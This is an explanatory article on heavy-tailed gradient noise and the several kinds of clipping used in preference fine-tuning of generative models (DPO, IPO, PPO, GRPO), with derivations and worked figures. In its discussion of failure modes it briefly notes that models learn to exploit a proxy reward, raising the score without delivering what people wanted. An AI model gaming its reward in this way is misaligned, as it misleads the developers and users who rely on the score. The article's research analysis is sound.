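# Heavy-tailed gradients and clipping in preference fine-tuning of generative models

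## What are preference fine-tuning, heavy tails and clipping?

Preference fine-tuning further trains a pretrained generative model on comparisons between outputs, or on a reward learned from such comparisons. Developers use it to make language models follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, and to make image and video generators produce results people like better. Like most neural-network training, it proceeds in small steps. At each step, the training program uses a small sample of the data to compute a gradient, which gives the direction to move the model's parameters to reduce a chosen measure of error fastest. The program then moves the parameters slightly in that direction.

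A gradient estimated from a small sample is noisy. If the noise is mild, the errors of successive steps largely cancel, but if it is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme values dominate it, a single unlucky sample can push the model further than many ordinary ones. The common safeguard is clipping, which caps the gradient or a number used to compute it. The term covers several operations that have different effects.

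### Preference pairs and the learned reward

Preference fine-tuning trains a model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge (usually a person, sometimes another model) has marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to collect these pairs. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on good example responses, then sample two responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model and ask labelers to choose the better one.

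Turning choices into something a program can optimize takes an assumption about how people choose. The popular one is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons that also serves to rate sports teams from match results. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and sets the chance that a judge prefers response A to response B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

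where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. A gap of 0 makes the choice a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to every score for one prompt changes nothing, so comparisons alone cannot fix the absolute level of a score. The model also allows each response just one score, which leaves no room for two groups of people who want opposite things.

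A reward model is a network trained to estimate these scores. Developers often start from the fine-tuned language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the pairs, which is small when the network scores the preferred response well above the other. The trained network's output is a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for what people want.

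The aim of the next stage is to raise the average reward without letting the model drift too far from where it started:

maximize: average reward − β × KL(model, reference model).

The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(model probability / reference probability) over outputs sampled from the model being trained, and the coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that without the penalty, the model might learn to produce high-scoring outputs that are neither useful nor diverse. Rafailov and colleagues add that the reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it was trained on.

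### DPO: training on the pairs directly

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. In the objective's exact solution, the best model's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues solve this equation for the reward r, which equals β × log(best model's probability / reference probability) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is impractical to compute because it requires a sum over every possible response, but it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt.

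What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Let m be the margin, which measures how much more the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference model does:

m = log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

DPO loss for one pair = −log σ(β × m)

Here π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref the probability under the reference model. The two models start out identical, so every pair begins with a margin of 0 and a loss of log 2, about 0.69. With β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, a margin of 10 reduces the loss to about 0.31. A margin of 10 means that the model's odds on the preferred response have grown about 22,000-fold relative to the reference model's. Small changes per token (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) can produce this increase, because the log-probability of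 a response is a sum over all its tokens, and there may be a few hundred of them. As a pair's margin grows, the pair has less influence on the parameters.

Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall even as the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response loses probability faster.

Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO caught on only after some months, once people had found suitable data and discovered that it needed surprisingly low learning rates (the learning rate is the multiplier that turns a gradient into a step). Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B all used DPO or a variant of it. DPO is attractive because it is simple. The program needs a fixed file of pairs and two sets of log-probabilities, and it never has to generate text during training.

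### Online training: PPO and GRPO

The other route keeps the reward model and uses it to score outputs sampled from the current language model. Training then raises the probability of outputs that scored well and lowers the probability of those that scored badly. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces this family back to REINFORCE, a 1992 method that multiplies the gradient of an output's log-probability by its reward. Because raw rewards are noisy multipliers, later methods replace them with the advantage, which measures how much better an output did than a baseline, so an average output gets a multiplier near zero.

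Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), where the "policy" is the model in training, gets its baseline from a critic, an extra network that learns to predict the reward. Xiao and colleagues point out that PPO therefore has to load four networks: the model in training, the critic, the reference model and the reward model.

Sampling text is slow, so PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch of outputs. After the first step the model is no longer the one that wrote them. The program corrects for this with the probability ratio ρ, the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. With A for the advantage, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximize the average of

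min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ).

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. For a token with an advantage of +1, the expression stays flat at 1.2 once the ratio passes 1.2, so its gradient is zero and the token stops contributing to the update. If the ratio has dropped to 0.7, the minimum is the unclipped 0.7, and the gradient still pushes the probability back up. For a token with a negative advantage, the expression is flat when the ratio is below 0.8. The rule thus removes the gradient only for tokens whose probability has already moved far enough in the direction the advantage favors. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, a 2026 proposal to replace this rule, describes it as an approximation to a trust region (a limit on how far one update may change the model) that takes little compute. Schulman and colleagues tested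 PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, not on language.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the critic. For each prompt the program samples a group of outputs, 64 of them in the *DeepSeekMath* run, and compares them with one another:

advantage of output i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

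Every token of an output receives the same advantage, which then goes into the same clipped expression as in PPO. The KL penalty becomes a separate term in the loss instead of part of the reward. If four outputs earn rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Rewards of 0.509, 0.505, 0.505 and 0.501 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale.

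If all outputs in a group earn the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. DAPO, a GRPO variant that *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses for mathematics training, drops groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. It also allows different lower and upper limits on the ratio. GRPO became popular through reasoning tasks like these, where a program can check the answer, and much of what researchers know about it comes from such tasks rather than from human preferences.

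### Gradient noise and the tail index

The loss on a dataset is an average over examples, so its exact gradient is the average of the gradients of all the examples. Computing that at every step would take far too long, so the program draws a batch of perhaps a few dozen examples and averages their gradients instead. *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban, 2019) defines gradient noise as the batch gradient minus the gradient over all the data. In DPO, an example is one preference pair. In online training, the current model generates the outputs, so "all the data" means every output it could produce, weighted by how likely that output is.

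Gradient noise is a vector with one number for each parameter of the model. Researchers study either the vector's norm (its overall length) or its entries one at a time, and the two approaches can lead to different conclusions. In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) took an example from earlier work that had treated each entry separately, and found that its noise was well concentrated when they looked at the whole vector.

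*On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021) treats a quantity as heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a large value t falls off like t to the power −α. The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. With an index of 1.5, a value ten times larger is only about 32 times rarer. With Gaussian noise (the bell curve), by contrast, values more than 3 standard deviations from the mean turn up about once in 370 draws, and values more than 30 away in effect never do. If the index is 2 or below, the variance is infinite, and if it is 1 or below, even the mean does not exist.

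Variance computed from a finite file can't literally be infinite. The term "infinite variance" describes an estimate that keeps growing as more samples are drawn, because eventually a value arrives that outweighs everything before it. Zhang and colleagues note that their theory also applies when the variance is finite but too large to be of practical use.

Papers differ in what they count as heavy-tailed and in how they define the index, which makes them harder to compare. Garg and colleagues allow any positive index, with a Gaussian at infinity, so they count noise with an index of 5 as heavy-tailed even though its variance is finite. Zhang and colleagues use the term only for noise without a finite variance. Şimşekli and colleagues fit their measurements to the stable distributions, whose index goes up to 2, the Gaussian case. Below 2, the stable index equals the power-law exponent. At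 2 they differ, because a stable distribution with index 2 has finite variance, while a power-law exponent of 2 still implies infinite variance. The figures below use the power-law exponent.

The tail index α determines how much a larger batch reduces the noise. Averaging 64 independent draws of Gaussian noise shrinks its typical size by a factor of √64, or 8. When α is 1.5, the largest of B draws tends to grow like B^(1/α), and the tail is so heavy that this draw determines the size of the whole sum. Dividing by B to get the average therefore shrinks the noise by a factor of B^(1 − 1/α), which for 64 draws is 64^(1/3), or 4. Shrinking it by a factor of 8 would take 512 draws. When α is 1.2, averaging 64 draws only halves the noise.

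*From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD* (Hübler, Fatkhullin and He, 2024) has the same exponent in its bound on how batch size reduces noise. The original DPO experiments used 64 pairs per batch by default, so the comparison is realistic if the noise there has such a tail. By the generalized central limit theorem, the average of many draws with a tail index of 1.5 approximately follows a stable distribution with the same index, so averaging does not remove the heavy tail, and occasional batches will still be very far off.

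### Operations that share a name

Norm clipping is the oldest gradient-clipping method used here. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio proposed it in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) to address explosive gradient growth in networks that process a sequence step by step, not heavy-tailed sampling noise. If the batch gradient is longer than a threshold c, the method shrinks it to length c without changing its direction; otherwise, it leaves the gradient unchanged. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the practice "almost standard" in training large language models.

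Norm clipping acts after averaging, so it limits how far a bad example can move the model, but that example can still determine the direction of the step. For example, suppose that in a batch of 64 pairs, 63 have gradients of length 1, all pointing the same way, and one has a gradient of length 200 at right angles to them. The average has a component of 0.98 in the shared direction and 3.1 in the outlier's. Norm clipping with a threshold of 1 scales these to 0.30 and 0.95. The step still points mostly in the outlier's direction, and the contribution of the 63 ordinary pairs has shrunk by more than two thirds.

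Per-example clipping caps each gradient before averaging. With the same threshold, the components become 0.98 and 0.016. The outlier now counts for as much as any other pair, but the method introduces a clipping bias, which shifts where training settles. Computing a separate gradient for every example also takes more time and memory. The method is mainly used in private training, where capping the influence of each person's data helps guarantee that the finished model reveals little about anyone.

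Gradient normalization divides the gradient by its own length at every step, so a weak gradient produces as large a step as a strong one. A cruder version keeps only the sign of each entry. Hübler and colleagues observed in language-modelling runs that norm clipping with small fixed thresholds became more and more frequent until it happened at every step, at which point it is equivalent to gradient normalization.

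Ratio clipping, the PPO rule above, determines whether a token contributes to the update without measuring its gradient, so a contributing token's gradient can have any length. The rule also has no effect until the model has moved away from the one that wrote the outputs. The *DeepSeekMath* run made a single update after each round of sampling, so every ratio was still 1 when the program computed the gradient. Garg and colleagues list norm clipping, ratio clipping and a similar clip on the critic's loss as safeguards in standard PPO code, and they removed all three to see what the raw gradients looked like.

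Two further operations work on the rewards. Reward or advantage clipping limits these values to a fixed range before they multiply a gradient, which bounds the multiplier but not the gradient. Group normalization in GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within a group, which can shrink or enlarge advantages depending on how much those rewards differ. It is unrelated to the layer of the same name in image networks.

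| Operation | What it acts on | Where it is the default |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | The whole batch gradient, after averaging | Most training of large language models |
| Per-example clipping | Each example's gradient, before averaging | Differentially private training |
| Ratio clipping | Each token's term in the objective, through its probability ratio | PPO and GRPO |
| Reward or advantage clipping | The score that multiplies the gradient | Nowhere in the basic PPO and GRPO objectives; an optional extra |
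| Gradient normalization | The length of the gradient, or the size of each entry, at every step | Normalized and sign-based optimizers |
| Group normalization | Advantages among outputs for the same prompt | GRPO |

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also affects the size of the steps. Adam, the usual choice for PPO, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Multiplying every gradient by ten therefore leaves the steps almost unchanged. Clipping can still help, because Adam-type methods can converge badly under heavy-tailed noise. Chezhegov, Klyukin and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Clipping Improves Adam-Norm and AdaGrad-Norm when the Noise Is Heavy-Tailed*, and also proved that clipping fixes the problem.

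### What remains to be settled

To tell whether heavy tails and clipping matter for preference fine-tuning, we need to know which parts of the DPO loss or the online objectives could produce extreme gradients, and whether anyone has measured such gradients in preference fine-tuning itself, rather than in pretraining, simulated robots or problems with checkable answers. If the tails are heavy, we also need to know whether clipping and normalization help training converge, and whether ratio clipping has the same effect.

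Clipping large gradients also reduces the influence of the examples that produce them, which may be the rare or contested preferences that developers most want a model to learn. People hope clipping will prevent several kinds of failure. DPO runs sometimes collapse, with a lasting loss of quality or diversity, and image and video generators may fail in ways specific to them. Models also learn to exploit a proxy reward, raising the score without giving people what they wanted. Unstable gradients might contribute to this, but training could also optimize for the wrong goal when gradients are perfectly stable.

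## Where could extreme gradients come from?

The gradient from one preference pair or one sampled output is a product of several factors, only some of which have a hard upper limit. Only a factor that can take very large values can give the gradient a heavy tail.

### The weight on a preference pair

The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(β × m), and its derivative with respect to the margin m is −β × σ(−β × m). The reference model never changes, so the margin depends on the parameters in training only through the log-probabilities of the two responses. By the chain rule,

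gradient for one pair = −β × σ(−β × m) × [∇ log π(preferred) − ∇ log π(rejected)],

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The number in front is the pair's weight. Because σ lies between 0 and 1, the size of the weight never exceeds β. At the starting margin of 0 the weight is β/2, so it can at most double during training, even if the label is wrong and the model comes to favor the other response overwhelmingly.

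Other preference losses lack this limit. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a DPO variant that Azar and colleagues proposed, uses the squared error (m − 1/(2β))², which pulls every margin toward a fixed target of 1/(2β). Its derivative, 2 × (m − 1/(2β)), keeps growing in magnitude as the margin moves away from the target in either direction. With β = 0.1, the target is 5, and the two weights compare as follows.

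| Margin | DPO weight | Relative to the start | IPO weight | Relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.099 | 2.0 | 110 | 11 |
| −10 | 0.073 | 1.5 | 30 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.5 | 10, lowering the margin | 1 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.01 | 90, lowering the margin | 9 |

Only the relative columns are comparable, since the learning rate can offset a constant factor. If a few pairs have extreme margins, IPO gives them extreme weights, while DPO's logistic function limits their weights.

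In DPO, the log-probability gradients of the preferred and rejected responses always have equal and opposite weights, and these weights stay bounded as the rejected response becomes less likely. An analysis by Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, seems to contradict this. It differentiates the loss with respect to each response's probability divided by its reference probability, and for the rejected response that derivative grows without limit as the response becomes less likely. If β is 0.1, the preferred response is as likely as at the start and the rejected one has become a million times less likely, the derivative is about 20,000. But training adjusts parameters, and the gradient of the rejected response's ratio with respect to the parameters is the ratio itself, here one millionth, times ∇ log π(rejected). Multiplying the two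 leaves a weight of about 0.02 on ∇ log π(rejected). Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO suppresses rejected responses faster than it promotes preferred ones, but their argument treats the two ratios as if training could move them freely, and they did not test it by training a model.

A pair's gradient is therefore never longer than β times the sum of the lengths of its two log-probability gradients. If the log-probability gradients are heavy-tailed, the DPO gradients can be too, but the loss can't produce a heavy tail by itself.

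### Response length

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is the sum of the token gradients. The length of that sum would grow in proportion to the number of tokens if the token gradients all pointed the same way, and with the square root of that number if their directions were unrelated. A 2,000-token response would have a gradient 20 times as long as that of a 100-token response in the first case, and about 4.5 times as long in the second. The true factor is presumably in between, since tokens in one response share a context and affect many of the same parameters.

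DPO does not divide a response's reward by its length. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that DPO therefore favors long responses, and tests a length-normalized version of its own method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Normalization significantly hurt results on two of the benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. *SimPO* (2024), which proposes a preference loss based on average log-probability per token, reports that adding length normalization to ordinary DPO helped significantly only when the preference data had a strong length bias, and had no effect when preferred and rejected responses were about equally long. If oversized gradients from long responses were a general problem for DPO, normalization should have helped more often. These results aren't conclusive, though, because normalization also changes what the model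 optimizes, from total reward to reward per token.

In online training, the weight of a long response depends on how the program averages the loss over tokens. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PPO and GRPO usually divide each response's total loss by its length, so every response counts equally. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives longer responses proportionally more influence.

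### Rare tokens

For each position in a response, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The gradient of the log-probability of the token that occurs, taken with respect to the scores, has one entry per token. The entry is 1 minus the token's probability for the token that occurs, and the negative of the token's probability for every other token.

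If a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the response contains the first token, the gradient is (0.10, −0.09, −0.01), with length 0.13. If the response contains the third token, the gradient is (−0.90, −0.09, 0.99), with length 1.34, about ten times as long. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a token of probability π, the length lies between roughly 1 − π and √2 × (1 − π), so it never exceeds √2, about 1.41. For a token with probability 0.99, the length is at most about 0.014.

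The length comes close to √2 when the model is nearly certain of one token and the response contains another. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) cites earlier studies that identified improbable tokens at positions where the model is otherwise confident as a main cause of unstable training. The length accounts for only a little of that effect, because an improbable token still gives a length of about 1 where the model is unsure, so confidence adds at most 41%.

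Preference datasets may contain more low-probability tokens than online training does. A model that samples its own outputs picks a token of probability 0.001 about once in a thousand opportunities, but a dataset of responses from people or other models can contain many tokens that the model being trained would almost never produce. DPO also lowers the probability of rejected responses. As their tokens become less likely, the gradients of those tokens approach their maximum length, while the gradients of preferred tokens shrink as their probability approaches 1.

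Rare tokens can make some token gradients a hundred times larger than others, but no token's gradient with respect to the output scores can have a norm above √2. An unbounded tail would have to come from further back in the network.

### The network's own sensitivity

The training program computes the parameter gradients by working backward from the output scores through the layers, and each layer stretches or shrinks the gradient. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) derives the gradient for the last layer's parameters as the score gradient multiplied by the hidden state, the list of numbers that the layer takes as input. The length of this gradient is the score gradient's length times the hidden state's length. Most language models rescale the hidden state just before the last layer, so it adds little variation to the gradient's length.

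Gradients at earlier layers are harder to bound. Yang and colleagues assume that each layer multiplies the length of a gradient by a factor between two fixed positive constants, which keeps the gradient's length at any layer between two constant multiples of 1 − π. But the factors compound across layers, so if each of 28 layers multiplied the length by anything from 0.9 to 1.2, the overall factor could range from 0.05 to 165. The theorem therefore allows the gradients of two tokens with the same probability to differ in length by a factor of more than 3,000. *Sharpness-Controlled Group Relative Policy Optimization with Token-Level Probability Shaping* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to the full parameter gradient, with the same kind of constants.

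In the training steps that Yang and colleagues examined, gradient length over all parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − π, so sensitivity did not outweigh the effect of token probability in typical cases. These results reveal little about the tail, because they describe typical cases and the plots of how far each token's probability moved leave out the most extreme 1%.

### Do rare tokens dominate the updates?

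The experiments on this question all use online training on problems with checkable answers, not human preferences. Yang and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model during GRPO training on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. They sorted the sampled tokens into four groups by probability and averaged results over ten random batches. The lowest group, with probabilities below 0.25, had by far the largest gradients. Updating the model using only that group changed the probabilities of all tokens in much the same pattern as a full update. It also changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than an update using only those tokens did. A full update is meant to make tokens in well-scored answers more likely, but it did so for slightly fewer than half of the high-probability tokens in those answers.

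The researchers then reduced the influence of rare tokens in two ways. The first method multiplies each token's advantage by a number that rises from 0.7 for the least likely tokens to 1 for the most likely. The second updates on tokens with probability up to 0.5 first and on the rest afterward. On the puzzles, the first method improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance over plain GRPO by 35.9%, the second by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. The gains on mathematics were much smaller. With one training set, average accuracy rose from 39.0% to 40.0% with the first method and 39.6% with the second. With another, it rose from 39.8% to 41.1% and 40.7%. All runs used the same random seed, so differences of about a point are hard to interpret.

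Le and colleagues also gave rare tokens less weight and raised a 3-billion-parameter model's puzzle accuracy from 0.39 to 0.63. The gradient length had fewer spikes during training. When they instead gave rare tokens extra weight, performance was about the same as with plain GRPO. If the large gradients of rare tokens had been holding GRPO back, amplifying them should have made performance worse.

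Huang, Meng and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) made the opposite recommendation in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*. They confirmed that rare tokens supply most of the total gradient in a DAPO step, but they attribute the improvement to this. When they stopped the model from sampling the least likely tokens, which together made up 5% of the probability at each position, performance dropped substantially. This shows that the model needs to try unusual tokens, but it doesn't show that those tokens need large gradients.

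Their second experiment is more direct. On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, DAPO alone reached an average accuracy of 42.1% over three sets of competition problems. Accuracy rose to 43.8% when rare tokens got more weight and to 43.1% with the method of Yang and colleagues, which gives them less, so opposite changes both appeared to help. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts differed more. It was 57.9% for DAPO alone, 62.3% with more weight on rare tokens and 53.6% with less. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the weighting, because the method that reduced the weight trained unstably with DAPO's usual upper limit on the probability ratio and ran with a tighter one.

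The stability of training can depend on the direction in which an update moves probability as well as on the update's size. In *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 on mathematics using one kind of token at a time. They call a token a peak if its probability is at least the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens at that position, and a valley otherwise. Training only on peaks in well-scored answers was stable but soon stopped improving the model. Training only on peaks in badly scored answers made the model collapse into random text, because lowering a likely token's probability spreads that probability over many other tokens. Training only on valleys in well-scored answers caused a similar collapse. Training only on valleys in badly scored answers often helped at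 first, but then the model became repetitive. When they combined well-scored and badly scored answers, the run using only valleys was more stable than the run using only peaks, although peaks tend to have smaller gradients.

### The advantage

In online training, the gradient of a token's log-probability gets multiplied by the advantage. Group normalization puts a firm limit on this factor. After the program subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages in a group of G outputs add up to 0 and their squares add up to G. If one advantage is a, the other G − 1 must add up to −a, and their squares must total at least a²/(G − 1), which happens when they are all equal. So

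a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G, which gives |a| ≤ √(G − 1).

The limit is √7, or 2.65, for 8 outputs and 7.94 for the 64 outputs in the *DeepSeekMath* run. An output reaches the limit when all the others in its group have equal rewards, for example when only one of eight answers is correct. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation lowers the limit slightly, to 2.47 for 8 outputs.

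Group normalization removes the scale of the rewards, so even rewards with infinite variance would give bounded advantages. For example, a score of a million gets an advantage of 2.65 when the other seven scores in the group are zero. The drawback is that a negligible difference, perhaps due to reward model error, can have the same influence as a large one.

PPO's basic formula does not limit the advantage in this way, because the advantage depends on the raw reward and the critic's prediction. Dividing advantages by their standard deviation over a whole batch would impose a looser limit, which would be 22.6 for 512 values.

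Other ways of normalizing can reintroduce large factors. YSS and colleagues propose training only on outputs with positive advantages, and work out the effect for rewards of 0 or 1. If the model solves a prompt with probability q, dividing by the number of successful outputs multiplies that prompt's gradient by (1 − q)/q, which is 99 when q is 1%. They divide by the group size instead, which gives a factor of 1 − q.

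### The probability ratio

For a single token, the probability ratio ρ can't exceed 1 divided by the token's probability under the model that produced it. This limit is about 1.11 for a token with probability 0.9 and 1,000 for one with probability 0.001, so rare tokens can have much larger ratios. YSS and colleagues found that ratios in their runs varied most for low-probability tokens. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) cites statistics from DAPO in which the tokens that ratio clipping removed had probabilities of at most about 0.15.

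Large values can still arise in two ways under the PPO rule. First, the rule removes a token with a negative advantage only when the ratio has fallen too low, so a token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 50 contributes with a weight of −50. Second, in the GRPO gradient that Yang and colleagues derive, the KL penalty adds β × (π_ref/π − 1) to a token's weight, and ratio clipping does not affect this term. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 in the reference model to 0.0001 in the current one, π_ref/π is 5,000. Even with their small β of 0.001, this adds 5 to the weight, more than any advantage in a group of 8. The model would rarely sample such a token, and very large values that occur with very small probability produce a heavy tail.

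Ratios for whole responses are far more volatile, because they multiply the ratios of all the tokens. Suppose that the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that a typical token's probability has changed by about 5%. Over T tokens, the variance of the summed logarithms is 0.0025 × T. If the sum is approximately Gaussian, the average of the squared ratio, divided by the square of the average ratio, is

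exp(0.0025 × T).

The mean squared ratio is about 12 for 1,000 tokens and 22,000 for 4,000 tokens, where a value of 1 would mean no variation. At 4,000 tokens, averaging over 22,000 responses would still leave a typical error as large as the average. Half of all responses would have a ratio below 0.007, and fewer than one response in a thousand would account for half of the average.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove a more general formula in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*. The variance of the whole-response ratio equals a product over tokens, minus 1, so it grows exponentially with length. They also measured the logarithm of the running product of token ratios while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with responses of up to 8,000 tokens. Its standard deviation grew like the square root of the token's position, as it would if the tokens'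 contributions were independent.

The spread in that run was evidently much smaller than 0.05 per token. Up to 20% of late tokens fell outside fixed limits of 0.5 and 5 on the running product. If the logarithms were roughly Gaussian, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 for the whole product and an average squared ratio of about 1.4. The explosion at 4,000 tokens is therefore a risk for runs that drift further from the model that produced the outputs. Standard PPO and GRPO avoid the product by using each token's ratio separately, but this biases the gradient. DPO also compares whole-response probabilities, but only through the margin, where the logistic function caps their effect.

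A product of this kind has a finite variance, however large. A true power law can appear when outputs are continuous numbers, such as the movements of a simulated robot. Let the old policy draw an action x from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the current policy use a wider Gaussian with standard deviation s. The ratio is

ρ(x) = (1/s) × exp[(x²/2) × (1 − 1/s²)].

It grows exponentially in x², while the chance of drawing an action beyond x shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/2). Combining the two, the probability that the ratio exceeds a large value t falls like t to the power −α, apart from a slowly changing factor, with

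α = s²/(s² − 1).

For s = 1.2 the tail index is 3.3, and for s = 1.5 it is 1.8. The variance is infinite when s is at least √2, about 1.41. If the current policy is narrower than the old one, the ratio never exceeds 1/s. The variance is therefore infinite only if the policy has become considerably more varied since it collected its data.

Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Importance Sampling*, argue that ratios with a tail index of 2 or less give the gradient infinite variance too. They assume only that the rest of the gradient is nonzero with positive probability, but their proof also needs it to stay away from zero where the ratio is large. Ratio clipping is designed to make it zero there when the advantage is positive. In their robot simulations, the variance of the gradient was nearly identical for PPO and for the alternative they propose to avoid infinite variance.

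### What "heavy-tailed" can mean for finite data

None of these mechanisms can produce infinite gradient variance in the strict sense in DPO, because the preference dataset is finite. The same holds for online training of a language model, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many outputs. This argument does not cover image generators that sample continuous noise.

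The term "heavy-tailed" is still useful for describing the range of values that training encounters. If gradient lengths follow a power law with a tail index of 1.5 between 1 and 1,000, their variance is finite, at about 83. But even with the upper limit, about 6% of batches of 64 pairs contain a gradient longer than 100, which makes up more than a third of the combined length of all 64.

The limit is also hard to detect. Gradients longer than 500 account for about 30% of the average squared length in this example, but only one pair in 17,000 has one. A researcher who measured 1,000 pairs would usually see none and would underestimate the variance. Pooling measurements from a longer stretch of training, however, can make Gaussian noise look heavy-tailed. If the size of the noise changes as the model learns, the pooled measurements contain many more extreme values than a single Gaussian would,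 even if the noise is Gaussian at every step.

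## Has gradient noise in preference fine-tuning been shown to be heavy-tailed?

No one appears to have published a tail index estimate for gradient noise in DPO, or in online training of a language model on human preferences. The most thorough measurements come from simulated robots. Newer ones cover language models in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. One study of DPO tracks how training weight spreads over preference pairs, rather than the tail of the gradient noise. Several of these results depend on the choice of estimator, because the common ones can give a low tail index even when the noise is not heavy-tailed.

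### How the estimators work and where they fail

The stable-law estimator relies on how fast sums grow. The sum of m independent draws from a symmetric stable distribution with index α is typically m^(1/α) times as large as a single draw. For 100 draws the factor is 10 if the noise is Gaussian, about 22 if the index is 1.5, and 100 if it is 1. The estimator splits the data into blocks of m numbers, adds up each block, and computes

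1/α = (average of log|block sum| − average of log|single value|) / log m.

The formula does not treat the largest values differently from the rest. Anything that makes sums grow faster than √m lowers the estimate, and correlation within the blocks can do this by itself. If all 100 numbers in a block are equal, their sum is 100 times as large as each of them, and the estimate is 1 whatever distribution they came from. Garg and colleagues ran existing estimators of this kind on Gaussian noise confined to a few directions and got 1.1, although the right answer is 2.

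Unequal scales have a similar effect. Suppose that a model's parameters all have independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for 90% of them and 1 for the other 10%, and that the two groups are well mixed. In blocks of 8,192 numbers, the noisier 10% determines almost all of each sum, while the other 90% mostly determines the average logarithm of the single values. The formula then gives an index of 1.20, even though every parameter's noise is exactly Gaussian and no batch would produce an extreme gradient.

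This weakness is central to a dispute that began in 2019, when Şimşekli and colleagues used the estimator to argue that gradient noise in deep learning is not Gaussian and that its heavy tails help training reach wide minima, which tend to generalize better. But their method treats the coordinates of the noise vector as independent draws from one distribution. Pooling them mixes differences between parameters within one batch with differences between batches for one parameter, and only the second kind can make a single batch disrupt training. Noise can look Gaussian across batches while the values across coordinates look like a power law, as in the example above. Garg and colleagues add that the multivariate version needs noise of equal size in every direction, and they credit Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues and Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2021) with pointing out similar limitations.

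Panigrahi, Somani and colleagues (2019) instead projected the noise onto 1,000 random directions and measured the share of projections that passed the Anderson-Darling test, a standard check of whether a sample could have come from a Gaussian. But each projection sums contributions from all the parameters, so by the central limit theorem it can look Gaussian even if individual parameters have outliers, as long as their variances are finite and they are only weakly dependent. A failed test also doesn't necessarily mean the noise is heavy-tailed, since a uniform distribution, which has no tails, fails too.

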